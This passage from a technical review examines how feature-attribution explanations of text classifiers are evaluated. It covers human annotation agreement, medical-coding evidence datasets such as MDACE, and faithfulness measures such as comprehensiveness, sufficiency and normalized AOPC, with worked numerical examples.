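Tied scores can also distort the result. On Evidence Inference, attention had an AUPRC of 0.506, while gradients from the same model had 0.016. If a method gives almost every token the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points, with a precision of 1 at zero recall and about 0.014 at full recall. The area under a straight line between them is (1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507. Attention's score is so close to this that it may come from ties rather than from agreement with the doctors who marked the articles.

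### How well people agree with each other

Two people who choose the same label may mark different text. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a second annotator marks only "dull mess" in the film review. The two annotators then agree on eight of the ten tokens. Since one marks 40% of the tokens and the other 20%, we would expect them to agree on 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55.

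DeYoung and colleagues report the following agreement for six of the datasets. They did not collect repeated annotations for Evidence Inference.

| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 24 |

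These figures are probably a rough ceiling for a model's score. If people reach a token F1 of 0.62 on BoolQ, a model with the same score finds evidence about as well as a person does, by this measure. A higher score may only mean that the model has learned the habits of particular annotators. ExPred's 0.837 on FEVER is close to the human 0.871, while its 0.640 on MultiRC leaves more room for improvement.

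A highlighter can exceed the human figures, however. On film reviews, the UNIREX highlighter trained only on human rationales scored 0.895, compared with the human figure of 0.799. It may have learned what annotators typically mark, but the two scores may also have been computed against different annotations.

The figures for human agreement are uncertain. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the same annotator, which makes agreement look higher. Each film review had two annotators, so a token presumably counted as a majority choice only if both marked it. Each annotator would then have marked nearly all the majority's tokens, which is consistent with the reported recall of 0.989. The precision of 0.693 is probably a better guide to how well the two agreed.

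Agreement is lower when the label is a matter of opinion. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, for two collections of social media posts labelled for hate speech or offensive language. For the English collection, with three annotators per post, alpha was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales. For the Portuguese collection, with two experts, it was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales.

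Researchers usually combine such annotations by majority vote, which discards any word that only one of three people marked. Muscato and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the English posts twice, first with the words that a majority had marked and then with every word that anyone had marked. The second version had a much higher IOU F1 (0.495 compared with 0.141) but a much lower AUPRC (0.239 compared with 0.745). Token F1 hardly changed, at 0.534 and 0.504. They trained each version only once, but either could look clearly better depending on whether IOU F1 or AUPRC was the only measure reported.

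### Enough evidence or all of it

An annotator who has found enough evidence for a label may stop looking. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the documents, which shows how much the original annotators had left out. In the validation data, the original annotators marked 7.5% of the text in film reviews, while exhaustive annotation marked 19.1%. For Evidence Inference, the shares were 1.4% and 4.5%. These comparisons are approximate because the exhaustive sets contain fewer documents. Exhaustive marking is also expensive. Medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes per trial article, at a cost of $13.

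Precision and recall are both unreliable when annotators mark only some of the passages that support a label. For example, a hospital note might mention "hypertension" four times, with each mention enough to justify the hypertension code. The table counts mentions instead of tokens.

| Model highlights | Precision and recall if the annotator marked only the first mention | Precision and recall if the annotator marked all four |
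|---|---|---|
| First mention | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Third mention | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0.25 |
| All four mentions | 0.25 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If a word that supports the label appears four times in a document and the annotator marks only the first, a model that highlights only the third gets a recall of zero, even though its evidence is equally good. A model that highlights all four loses precision. Having annotators mark every occurrence solves both problems, but it lowers recall for models designed to give short highlights, where one occurrence is enough. Recall is therefore fair only if the annotator was asked to do what the model was designed to do, whether that is to mark all the evidence or just enough to support the label.

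### Evidence for medical codes

Medical coders face this choice constantly because hospital records are long and repetitive. CAML's developers had to ask a physician to rate its highlights because no public dataset showed which text supported each code. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) created such a dataset, *MDACE*, by hiring professional coders to annotate 302 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III.

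One team coded all 302 admissions for hospital billing and marked enough evidence to support each code. A second team coded 52 of the same admissions for physicians' fees and marked all the evidence for each code. Together they marked 9,499 spans, averaging about two tokens each.

| | Sufficient evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence spans | 3,936 | 5,563 |
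| Codes per admission | 11 | 31 |
| Spans per admission | 13 | 107 |
| Krippendorff's alpha before discussion | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha after discussion | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The sufficient annotations average just over one span per code, and the complete ones average more than three. Part of the difference comes from billing rules, because the teams coded for different purposes and relied on different notes.

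The agreement figures come from three admissions that both members of a team annotated independently. Much of the early disagreement was harmless. For example, the coders marked the same evidence in different places, or one skipped a code that billing did not require. They then reviewed each other's work, and a supervisor settled any remaining disputes. The later values of 0.97 and 0.96 therefore show that coders can reach a consensus. The earlier values are a more realistic comparison for a model that has to match a coder's first choice of text.

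Coders also disagree about the codes themselves. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two expert teams that had coded the same 110 patient visits. The teams shared 73% of their codes, measured by intersection over union. Removing the codes that a clinical audit found indefensible raised the overlap only to 77%. When only one team assigns a code, there is no agreed rationale to compare a classifier's highlights with.

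Cheng and colleagues also computed scores that ignore position, so a highlighted "hypertension" counts as correct wherever it occurs in the note, whichever mention the coder marked. They tested CAML and EffectiveCAN, a later convolutional model that also has separate attention for each code. The table gives F1 out of 100 on discharge summaries with sufficient evidence.

| Source of highlights | Tokens | Tokens, any position | Exact spans | Exact spans, any position |
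|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, attention | 21.4 | 28.5 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| EffectiveCAN, attention | 36.2 | 47.7 | 25.3 | 34.9 |
| EffectiveCAN, attention trained on marked evidence | 43.0 | 56.8 | 27.8 | 39.2 |

Ignoring the position of highlighted words raised EffectiveCAN's token scores by 12 to 14 points, so a good part of its apparent error came from highlighting the right words in a different place from the annotators. This adjustment can overstate agreement, because it counts "hr" as a match even when one occurrence means "heart rate" and the other means "hour".

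CAML's scores are low and vary widely between training runs. Its token F1 had a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs, one of which did much better than the others. A physician might accept a snippet from one trained version of CAML and reject the snippet from another, even if both versions predict codes equally well.

Agreement also depended on span length. In a sample of 50 cases, an EffectiveCAN model trained on marked evidence exactly matched 30 of 33 one-word spans but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For the longer spans, it often highlighted part of the phrase, such as "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease".

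### Training with and without marked evidence

Annotators have to mark evidence separately for every coding system and every new version of one, so training a model to highlight without marked evidence would save a lot of work. Edin and colleagues tested whether this was possible with a modified version of PLM-ICD, the coding model with a pretrained encoder. They trained one version only on codes, and another both on codes and to match its attention weights to the evidence marked in 181 MDACE summaries.

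Three other versions used no marked evidence but were trained with methods meant to discourage them from relying on irrelevant words. One method, token masking, finds a small set of tokens that is enough to predict the codes, hides around 90% of the text, and trains the model to give the same output as before. Another penalises the model if small changes to the input would greatly change its loss.

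Edin and colleagues also introduced a new way of producing highlights, AttInGrad, which multiplies two existing scores:

score of token n for code j = Aⱼₙ × ‖Xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ‖

Aⱼₙ is the attention weight. The second factor is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each number in the token's input vector Xₙ by the gradient of the code's output fⱼ with respect to that number. A token ranks highly only if both factors are high.

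Suppose an opening bracket has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient score of 0.1, while "hypertension" has 0.3 and 0.8. Attention alone would highlight the bracket. AttInGrad multiplies the two scores, which gives 0.06 for the bracket and 0.24 for "hypertension", so it highlights "hypertension" instead.

The table shows token F1 out of 100 on 61 test summaries, averaged over ten training runs.

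| Source of highlights | Trained on codes only | Trained on codes with token masking | Trained on codes and marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradients | 31.6 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

Without training on marked evidence, AttInGrad scored 41.5, nearly matching the 42.2 for attention trained on that evidence. It also reduced the share of cases with no highlight from 21.1% to 3.0%. Token masking added only 0.4 points to AttInGrad's score, far less than the three-to-five-point variation between training runs, so nearly all the improvement came from how tokens were scored.

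Much of AttInGrad's advantage over attention comes from ignoring punctuation and similar tokens, which made up 32.2% of the test text but only 5.8% of the evidence annotators marked. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these tokens to zero, F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 for attention and from 41.5 to 42.4 for AttInGrad, which narrowed the gap from five points to about two.

Training on marked evidence barely improved the model's gradient-based highlights, which rose from 31.6 to 32.0 (middle row of the table). They should have improved more if the model had begun to rely on the words that coders marked. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the training mainly corrected the attention weights without changing how the model chose its codes.

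### Near misses

A token F1 of about 42 sounds poor, but it is hard to tell from the number how often a coder would find the highlight useful. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, looked more closely at two of Edin and colleagues' models, the best one trained with marked evidence and the best one trained without it. They sorted 586 cases from the same test summaries into five groups:

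- An exact match contains the same tokens as the human rationale.
- A proximate match includes at least one token from every marked span, and any stray tokens lie within ten tokens of the evidence.
- A partial match shares at least one token but misses a marked span or includes tokens further away.
- The remaining two groups contain highlights with no shared token and cases where the model highlighted nothing.

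The model trained with marked evidence highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Few of these highlights were exact matches, and the exact ones often involved well-defined terms such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis". A near match may be almost as good for a coder who only needs to know where to look. But one correct token is a low standard, because these models break words into pieces, and Beckh and colleagues point out that a highlight may consist of just "pirin" from "aspirin".

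Two of the researchers compared the highlighted and marked text in the cases with no shared token. They found the same meaning in 46% of these cases for the model trained with marked evidence and 53% for the other, often because a model had found another mention of the same condition. If we count these as correct, the first model found suitable words in close to 90% of all cases. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers had only basic medical knowledge and ignored context. They would have counted "hypertension" in a patient's family history as equivalent to a diagnosis of the patient.

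Some of the human rationales were also doubtful. For a history of nicotine dependence, one coder marked only "in the distant past" in a sentence about how long the patient had smoked. A model that highlighted "smoked" would have scored zero. The 20 spans marked for this code contained 19 different wordings, while the 133 marked for essential hypertension contained only eight. Matching human marks is therefore much easier for some codes than for others.

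Beckh and colleagues expected the sufficient evidence to be a subset of the complete evidence. In the notes that both teams annotated, the teams agreed on 331 codes, but the sufficient evidence was a strict subset for only 55. That count excludes codes for which both teams marked identical text, so the sufficient evidence may have fallen within the complete evidence more often. Even so, we can't treat the complete annotations as the sufficient ones with more evidence added.

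The rule for counting a match also affects the results of newer systems. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to output its evidence before assigning each code. In MDACE, 74.5% of its evidence overlapped human marks by at least one token, but only 54.2% had an IOU above 0.5. When another language model judged whether the evidence had the same meaning, the F1 was 71.9%.

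*KREL* (2026), another coding system based on language models, reports that its quotes contained the marked text in 90.6% of 286 cases. This apparently better result covers only correctly predicted codes. The measure also does not penalise a long quote that contains a two-word diagnosis along with plenty of irrelevant text.

### Agreement and the model's reasons

High agreement shows that a model can often direct a reader to text that people regard as evidence, but the MDACE results show that this depends little on the model's decision. Of the 586 cases that Beckh and colleagues examined, the model trained with marked evidence predicted the right code in only 374. In the other 212, its highlight could still count as an exact match even though the model had not assigned the code and so there was no such decision for the highlight to explain.

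The evaluation leaves out the opposite kind of error, in which a model assigns a wrong code, because MDACE has no human rationale for that code. These are the cases in which a coder most needs to know what misled the model. Edin and colleagues argue that when a model relies on irrelevant features, its explanation can look plausible only if it doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning. They recommend improving faithfulness first and bringing the model's reasoning closer to people's, rather than pursuing agreement alone.

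A highlight that correctly shows what the classifier relied on can lower the score for agreement with human annotations. Beckh and colleagues found that the models sometimes highlighted a drug along with the condition, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles". Human coders would not accept the drug as the main evidence, since doctors can prescribe it for other reasons. If the classifier did rely on the drug's name, removing it from the highlight would raise agreement but hide a weakness that might cause errors for other patients.

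Human rationales may not contain the information a classifier needs. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that treating them as the standard is contradictory, because a highlight that resembles them may still do badly when researchers test its effect on the prediction.

One method's highlights can agree better with human annotations than another's, yet pick out words with less influence on the label. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention and LIME as explanations of the same classifier on film reviews. Attention agreed better with people, with an AUPRC of 0.417. LIME scored 0.280, hardly better than the 0.259 for random scores. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention.

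## Testing whether the highlighted text drives the label

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing part of the input, running the same classifier again and recording how its prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues included two such measures in ERASER, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which UNIREX also uses as training goals.

### Deleting the highlight or everything else

If m(x) is the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class for a text x, and r is the rationale, then:

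comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Both formulas use the probability of the class predicted from the full text, even if the classifier would label the shortened text differently. Suppose a classifier gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without "dull mess" the probability is 0.35, and with "dull mess" alone it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

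Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the classifier needed the highlighted words. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means those words alone almost reproduce the prediction. Either score can be negative if removing text makes the classifier more confident in its prediction.

A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the review also called the film "boring", deleting "dull mess" might hardly change the prediction, because "boring" would still be there. Comprehensiveness would be low even if the classifier had used both criticisms. In a review that calls a film "not good", deleting "not" could reverse the prediction, but "not" alone gives little evidence about the film, so its sufficiency would be poor.

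Neither measure penalises long highlights. Highlighting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency score of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness score, so a fair comparison needs highlights of similar length.

### Averaging over several lengths

When a method scores every token, someone has to decide how many tokens to delete. One option that DeYoung and colleagues describe is to use the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. For their main results, they instead deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the drops. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a 100-token review with a starting probability of 0.90, it might work as follows:

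| Tokens deleted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "negative" | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Drop | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The average drop is 1.52 / 5 ≈ 0.30. Averaged sufficiency works the same way, except that the classifier receives only the top tokens at each step.

Small differences in the formula affect the result. The formula printed in ERASER also counts a step where nothing is deleted and divides by six, which would give 0.25 here. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, instead averages over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, so its scores are not comparable with ERASER's.

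### Results from ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier for each dataset and scored the tokens using attention, gradients and LIME. The table gives averaged scores, with random token scores for comparison.

| Dataset | Comp., attention | Comp., gradients | Comp., LIME | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., LIME | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
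| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

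Plausibility and faithfulness appear to differ most sharply on Evidence Inference. Ranking tokens by attention gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.506 against the doctors' annotations, compared with 0.014 for random scores. Yet deleting the tokens with the most attention made the classifier slightly more confident, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002.

The 0.506 may come from tied scores rather than from higher attention weights on the evidence. Nearly equal weights would also explain why comprehensiveness was no better than random, so that result need not mean that the classifier did not use the evidence. The classifier was also poor, with a label F1 of 0.429, so it may not have relied on the evidence.

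MultiRC is a more convincing example because attention agreed with human rationales better than LIME did (0.244 compared with 0.208), but its comprehensiveness was only 0.036, compared with 0.213 for LIME. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME scored higher on both measures, so a method does not always have to trade one for the other.

LIME has an advantage in these tests because it calculates its scores by deleting words. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) mentions the related criticism that deletion tests may measure how similar two methods are rather than how faithful either is. Gradient methods delete no words, but they also had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets. Their sufficiency was slightly worse than attention's on five of the seven, so the evidence against attention depends partly on which measure is used.

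DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these tests to select-then-predict models, which they considered faithful by design.

### ExPred's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested ExPred using the token head's probabilities as importance scores. They call this version ExPred-Soft and compared it with ERASER's attention results.

| Dataset and method | Label F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
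| Movie Reviews, attention | 0.970 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Movie Reviews, ExPred-Soft | 0.880 | 0.385 | 0.163 |
| FEVER, attention | 0.870 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER, ExPred-Soft | 0.914 | 0.151 | 0.068 |
| MultiRC, attention | 0.655 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| MultiRC, ExPred-Soft | 0.726 | 0.157 | 0.031 |

ExPred-Soft did better on both measures for FEVER and MultiRC. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was three times as high, but its sufficiency was worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ExPred finds important words in these reviews but misses others needed for the prediction.

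Another possible explanation is that the two methods explain different classifiers, since their label F1 scores differ. ExPred's comprehensiveness might be 0.385 because it chose the right words, or because its classifier loses confidence whenever any words are missing. Testing random highlights would help separate these possibilities. Random highlights scored 0.058 on the film-review classifier from ERASER, but Zhang and colleagues report no such figure for ExPred's classifier.

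### Perfect explanations with different scores

Edin and colleagues show how much the classifier matters with two simple models that each add up the weights of four features. Each feature's correct importance is its weight, so both models have a perfect explanation. The researchers delete one feature at a time and average the total drop after each deletion, starting with the most important feature for comprehensiveness and the least important for sufficiency.

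| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, largest first | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| Total drops, most important first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Total drops, least important first | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect. Model 2 scores better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one feature. Relying on fewer features may be desirable, but it is a property of the model, not of the explanation.

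The highest possible comprehensiveness also depends on how the model combines features. Suppose 70% of a model's score depends on at least one of two words being present, and 30% on at least one of two others. Deleting one word from a pair has no effect while the other remains, so no order of deletion can give a comprehensiveness above 0.6. If the model instead needs both words in each pair, deleting either one removes that pair's share of the score, and the maximum rises to 0.925.

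### When human rationales do badly

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan applied both measures to human rationales, using six datasets and four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. If human rationales were a reliable standard, they should have scored well across all the datasets and classifiers.

On five of the six datasets, human rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, although RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier. The rationales' comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa and very low with the simpler classifiers. The same highlighted words can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on the classifier.

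Individual examples show different reasons for bad scores:

- An annotator checking when the album *No Way Out* came out marked the release date but not the title. With only the marked text, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.995.
- In a comment containing two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one. Deleting it lowered the probability by just 0.001, because the other attack was enough.
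- Nobody had marked anything in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", as there was no attack to mark. The empty highlight still had excellent sufficiency, with a drop of only 0.029, because the classifier predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text.

In the first two cases, the scores reveal real gaps in the annotations. In the last, the good score comes from the classifier's bias. To correct for such biases, Carton and colleagues measure the null difference, which is how far the probability falls when the classifier receives an empty text:

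N = m(x) − m(empty text)

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / N

They set negative differences to zero and limit both results to the range 0 to 1. With this version of sufficiency, higher is better. If the classifier in the earlier example gives an empty text a 0.30 probability of being negative, N is 0.60. Normalized comprehensiveness is 0.55 / 0.60 ≈ 0.92, and normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83.

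After this correction, highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. On FEVER, the correction removed most of the large gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims. Similar gaps between classes remained on film reviews and MultiRC, so bias does not explain them.

Scores can differ even between two versions of the same classifier. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the scores of the human rationales kept changing with further training, and sufficiency on FEVER changed considerably. A small difference in scores between two methods may therefore be due to when training stopped.

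A classifier can also lose confidence without making worse predictions. Human rationales had almost the same sufficiency on MultiRC and on SST, a dataset of film-review sentences. But giving RoBERTa only the rationales raised its accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST.

Carton and colleagues also checked the highlighted text for unnecessary words, which the basic measures can miss. They removed random parts of it and tracked sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If sufficiency worsens slowly but comprehensiveness falls quickly, the highlighted text probably contains several pieces of evidence that each support the label. They found this pattern on film reviews, SST and the comments. On MultiRC and e-SNLI, sufficiency worsened quickly and comprehensiveness fell slowly, which suggests that the highlighted words depend on one another.

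### Comparing a score with the best possible one

The null difference corrects for what a classifier predicts from an empty text, but not for how many words it uses or how it combines them. Edin and colleagues propose a more thorough correction. They search for the orders of deletion that give the lowest and highest possible scores for a particular classifier and text, and then rescale:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

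The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest score in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lowest, so the formula presumably contains a misprint. When the lowest score is subtracted, the perfect explanations of Models 1 and 2 both have a comprehensiveness of 1.

One study tested 12 language models and eight ways of scoring tokens. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

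Normalization often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. When Edin and colleagues compared models, the rank correlation between original and normalized scores was as low as 0.25, where 1 means an identical order. It was between 0.81 and 0.99 when they compared methods on the same model. ERASER's comparison of attention with LIME is therefore fairly safe from this problem, but the comparison of ExPred with attention is not. Comparisons between versions of UNIREX are not safe either, because each version is a separately trained classifier.

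Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences that had compared unnormalized scores across models, and they argue that some of those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined. But normalizing takes much more computation. The words in a text of n words can be removed in n! different orders, so they use an approximate search for all but the shortest texts. With BERT, the search took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token one. Models trained on AG News, a dataset of news topics, needed a search 200 times as wide. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports normalized AOPC alongside ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

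### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting "dull mess" from the film review leaves the ungrammatical sentence "This film is a from start to finish". The classifier was trained on complete texts, so its output may reflect the broken sentence more than the missing evidence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that deleting the words caused the change in that classifier's prediction. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, which contained no texts with words deleted in this way.

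Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then test its explanations by replacing each word with BERT's mask symbol. Every test compares the prediction for the original word with the prediction for the mask alone. Since the mask never appeared in this training, the prediction for it depends largely on the model's earlier training and random starting values. Different starting values could change every score even if the model learned the same things about the words.

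Hase and colleagues recommend training the classifier on incomplete texts as well. They add a copy of each training text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, and give it the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets and made the classifiers much less sensitive to missing text. It also helped far more than changing how they removed words, such as by replacing them with mask symbols instead of deleting them.

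This solution has to be part of training, so a hospital cannot use it to test a classifier already in use. Retraining that classifier on incomplete notes would produce a different one.

Sufficiency has a related weakness, because it measures the effect of everything outside the highlight. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports that training with rationales that had good sufficiency scores did not reliably improve classification. It also found that the scores reflected how the surrounding text affected the prediction. The paper recommends caution about calling any single score high or low, since researchers mostly use sufficiency to rank methods.

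Hase and colleagues also searched for the highlights with the best possible scores. Given equal computation, only a search method they designed consistently beat trying random highlights and keeping the best, while popular methods such as LIME did not. But when a method chooses highlights by their test scores, a good score is no longer independent evidence that the highlights are faithful.

### Telling informative highlights from random ones

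Many other deletion tests exist, and they can contradict one another. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give the example of a classifier that labels the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" positive. Of four methods for scoring the sentence's words, LIME ranked last on sufficiency but first when they counted how many top-scored words they had to delete before the label changed.

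To choose between such tests, they measured diagnosticity, the probability that a test prefers a more faithful explanation to a less faithful one:

D = P(test prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired explanations from LIME, word deletion or gradients with random explanations of the same predictions. They collected 8,000 pairs for each dataset and classifier. The table gives averages over three datasets. The diagnosticity scores are for BERT, and the last column shows how many times the test runs the classifier for each text.

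| Test | Diagnosticity | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Whether probability rises as more important words return | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Whether deleting more important words has more effect | 66.9% | 87 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 1 |

Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so the last test usually can't distinguish between the two explanations. Comprehensiveness did best overall, but in almost a quarter of cases it still didn't score the real explanation higher than the other one. It is therefore better for comparing methods over many texts than for deciding whether to trust a single highlight.

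Beating random scores is also a low standard. A test could correctly rank "dull mess" above "is to" and still be unable to rank "dull mess" against "start to finish". Deletion tests had an advantage in this comparison too, because some of the real explanations came from deleting words. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the approach to explanations written in ordinary language and uses edited models to create the pairs.

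Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, used diagnosticity to evaluate a partial form of deletion. They set random parts of each token's vector to zero according to its importance, instead of removing whole tokens. If a token has an importance of 0.8, about 80% of its vector remains in the sufficiency test and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test. This method uses every token's score, so it doesn't require choosing a highlight length.

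Diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These figures are much lower than those of Chan and colleagues, and three of the four are below the 0.5 expected by chance. This may be partly because Zhao and Aletras set negative drops to zero, so two explanations can tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The two studies also shared only two datasets, SST and AG News, and mostly used different methods to score the words. The improvement supports gentler deletion, but a diagnosticity close to 0.5 is weak evidence that the test can identify a faithful explanation. Partly erased vectors are also unlike most of what the classifier processed in training.

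### Training a new classifier on the remaining text

Another way to avoid unfamiliar text is to delete the highlighted words from every training text, train a new classifier on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. This test is known as ROAR. A large drop means the highlighted words contained information that the new classifier could not get from the remaining text.

Training a new classifier without the highlighted words does not show whether the original classifier used them. Suppose the original relies entirely on "dull mess" and ignores "start to finish", which is also common in bad reviews. A new classifier trained without "dull mess" can learn to use "start to finish" and be almost as accurate. The small drop in accuracy would suggest that the highlight was unimportant, although it was all the original classifier had used. As Hase and colleagues point out, this kind of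 test also evaluates a whole set of explanations at once, so it cannot show whether a particular highlight is faithful. A separate evaluator like the one Jethani and colleagues trained can assess individual highlights, but its predictions may also differ from the original classifier's.

Retraining is more useful for finding out how much information a rationale contains. Carton and colleagues trained one RoBERTa classifier on human rationales alone and another on full texts. When both were tested on rationales alone, the one trained on rationales was more accurate on four of the six datasets. On three of those four, it was also more accurate than a classifier trained and tested on full texts. Human rationales can therefore contain enough evidence for a good classifier, even when one trained on full texts makes poor use of them.

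### Choosing between conflicting tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists another test, which checks whether a method's importance scores add up to the total change in the classifier's output. Some methods guarantee this by design, so they pass even if they assign the wrong share to each word. With so many tests available, a developer could report whichever one favours a particular method.

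Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most of these tests check different claims about the classifier rather than offering rival measures of the same thing. Comprehensiveness tests whether a prediction depends on certain words, and sufficiency tests whether those words are enough to support it. Readers can't tell from a highlight alone which claim is intended.

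They use a model with four features to prove that the choice can matter. The model gives the predicted class a probability of 1 when all four features are present, and deleting each one separately lowers that probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table compares three explanations of this prediction, with values rescaled to probabilities. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance scores and the actual drops, so lower is better.

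| Importance scores | Highlighted features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but its two highlighted features score worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This is possible because the effect of deleting two features together can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects.

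Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a test according to how people will use the explanation. In their account, each test requires deciding what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Their analysis covers only tests of a fixed model, so it excludes tests that retrain it.

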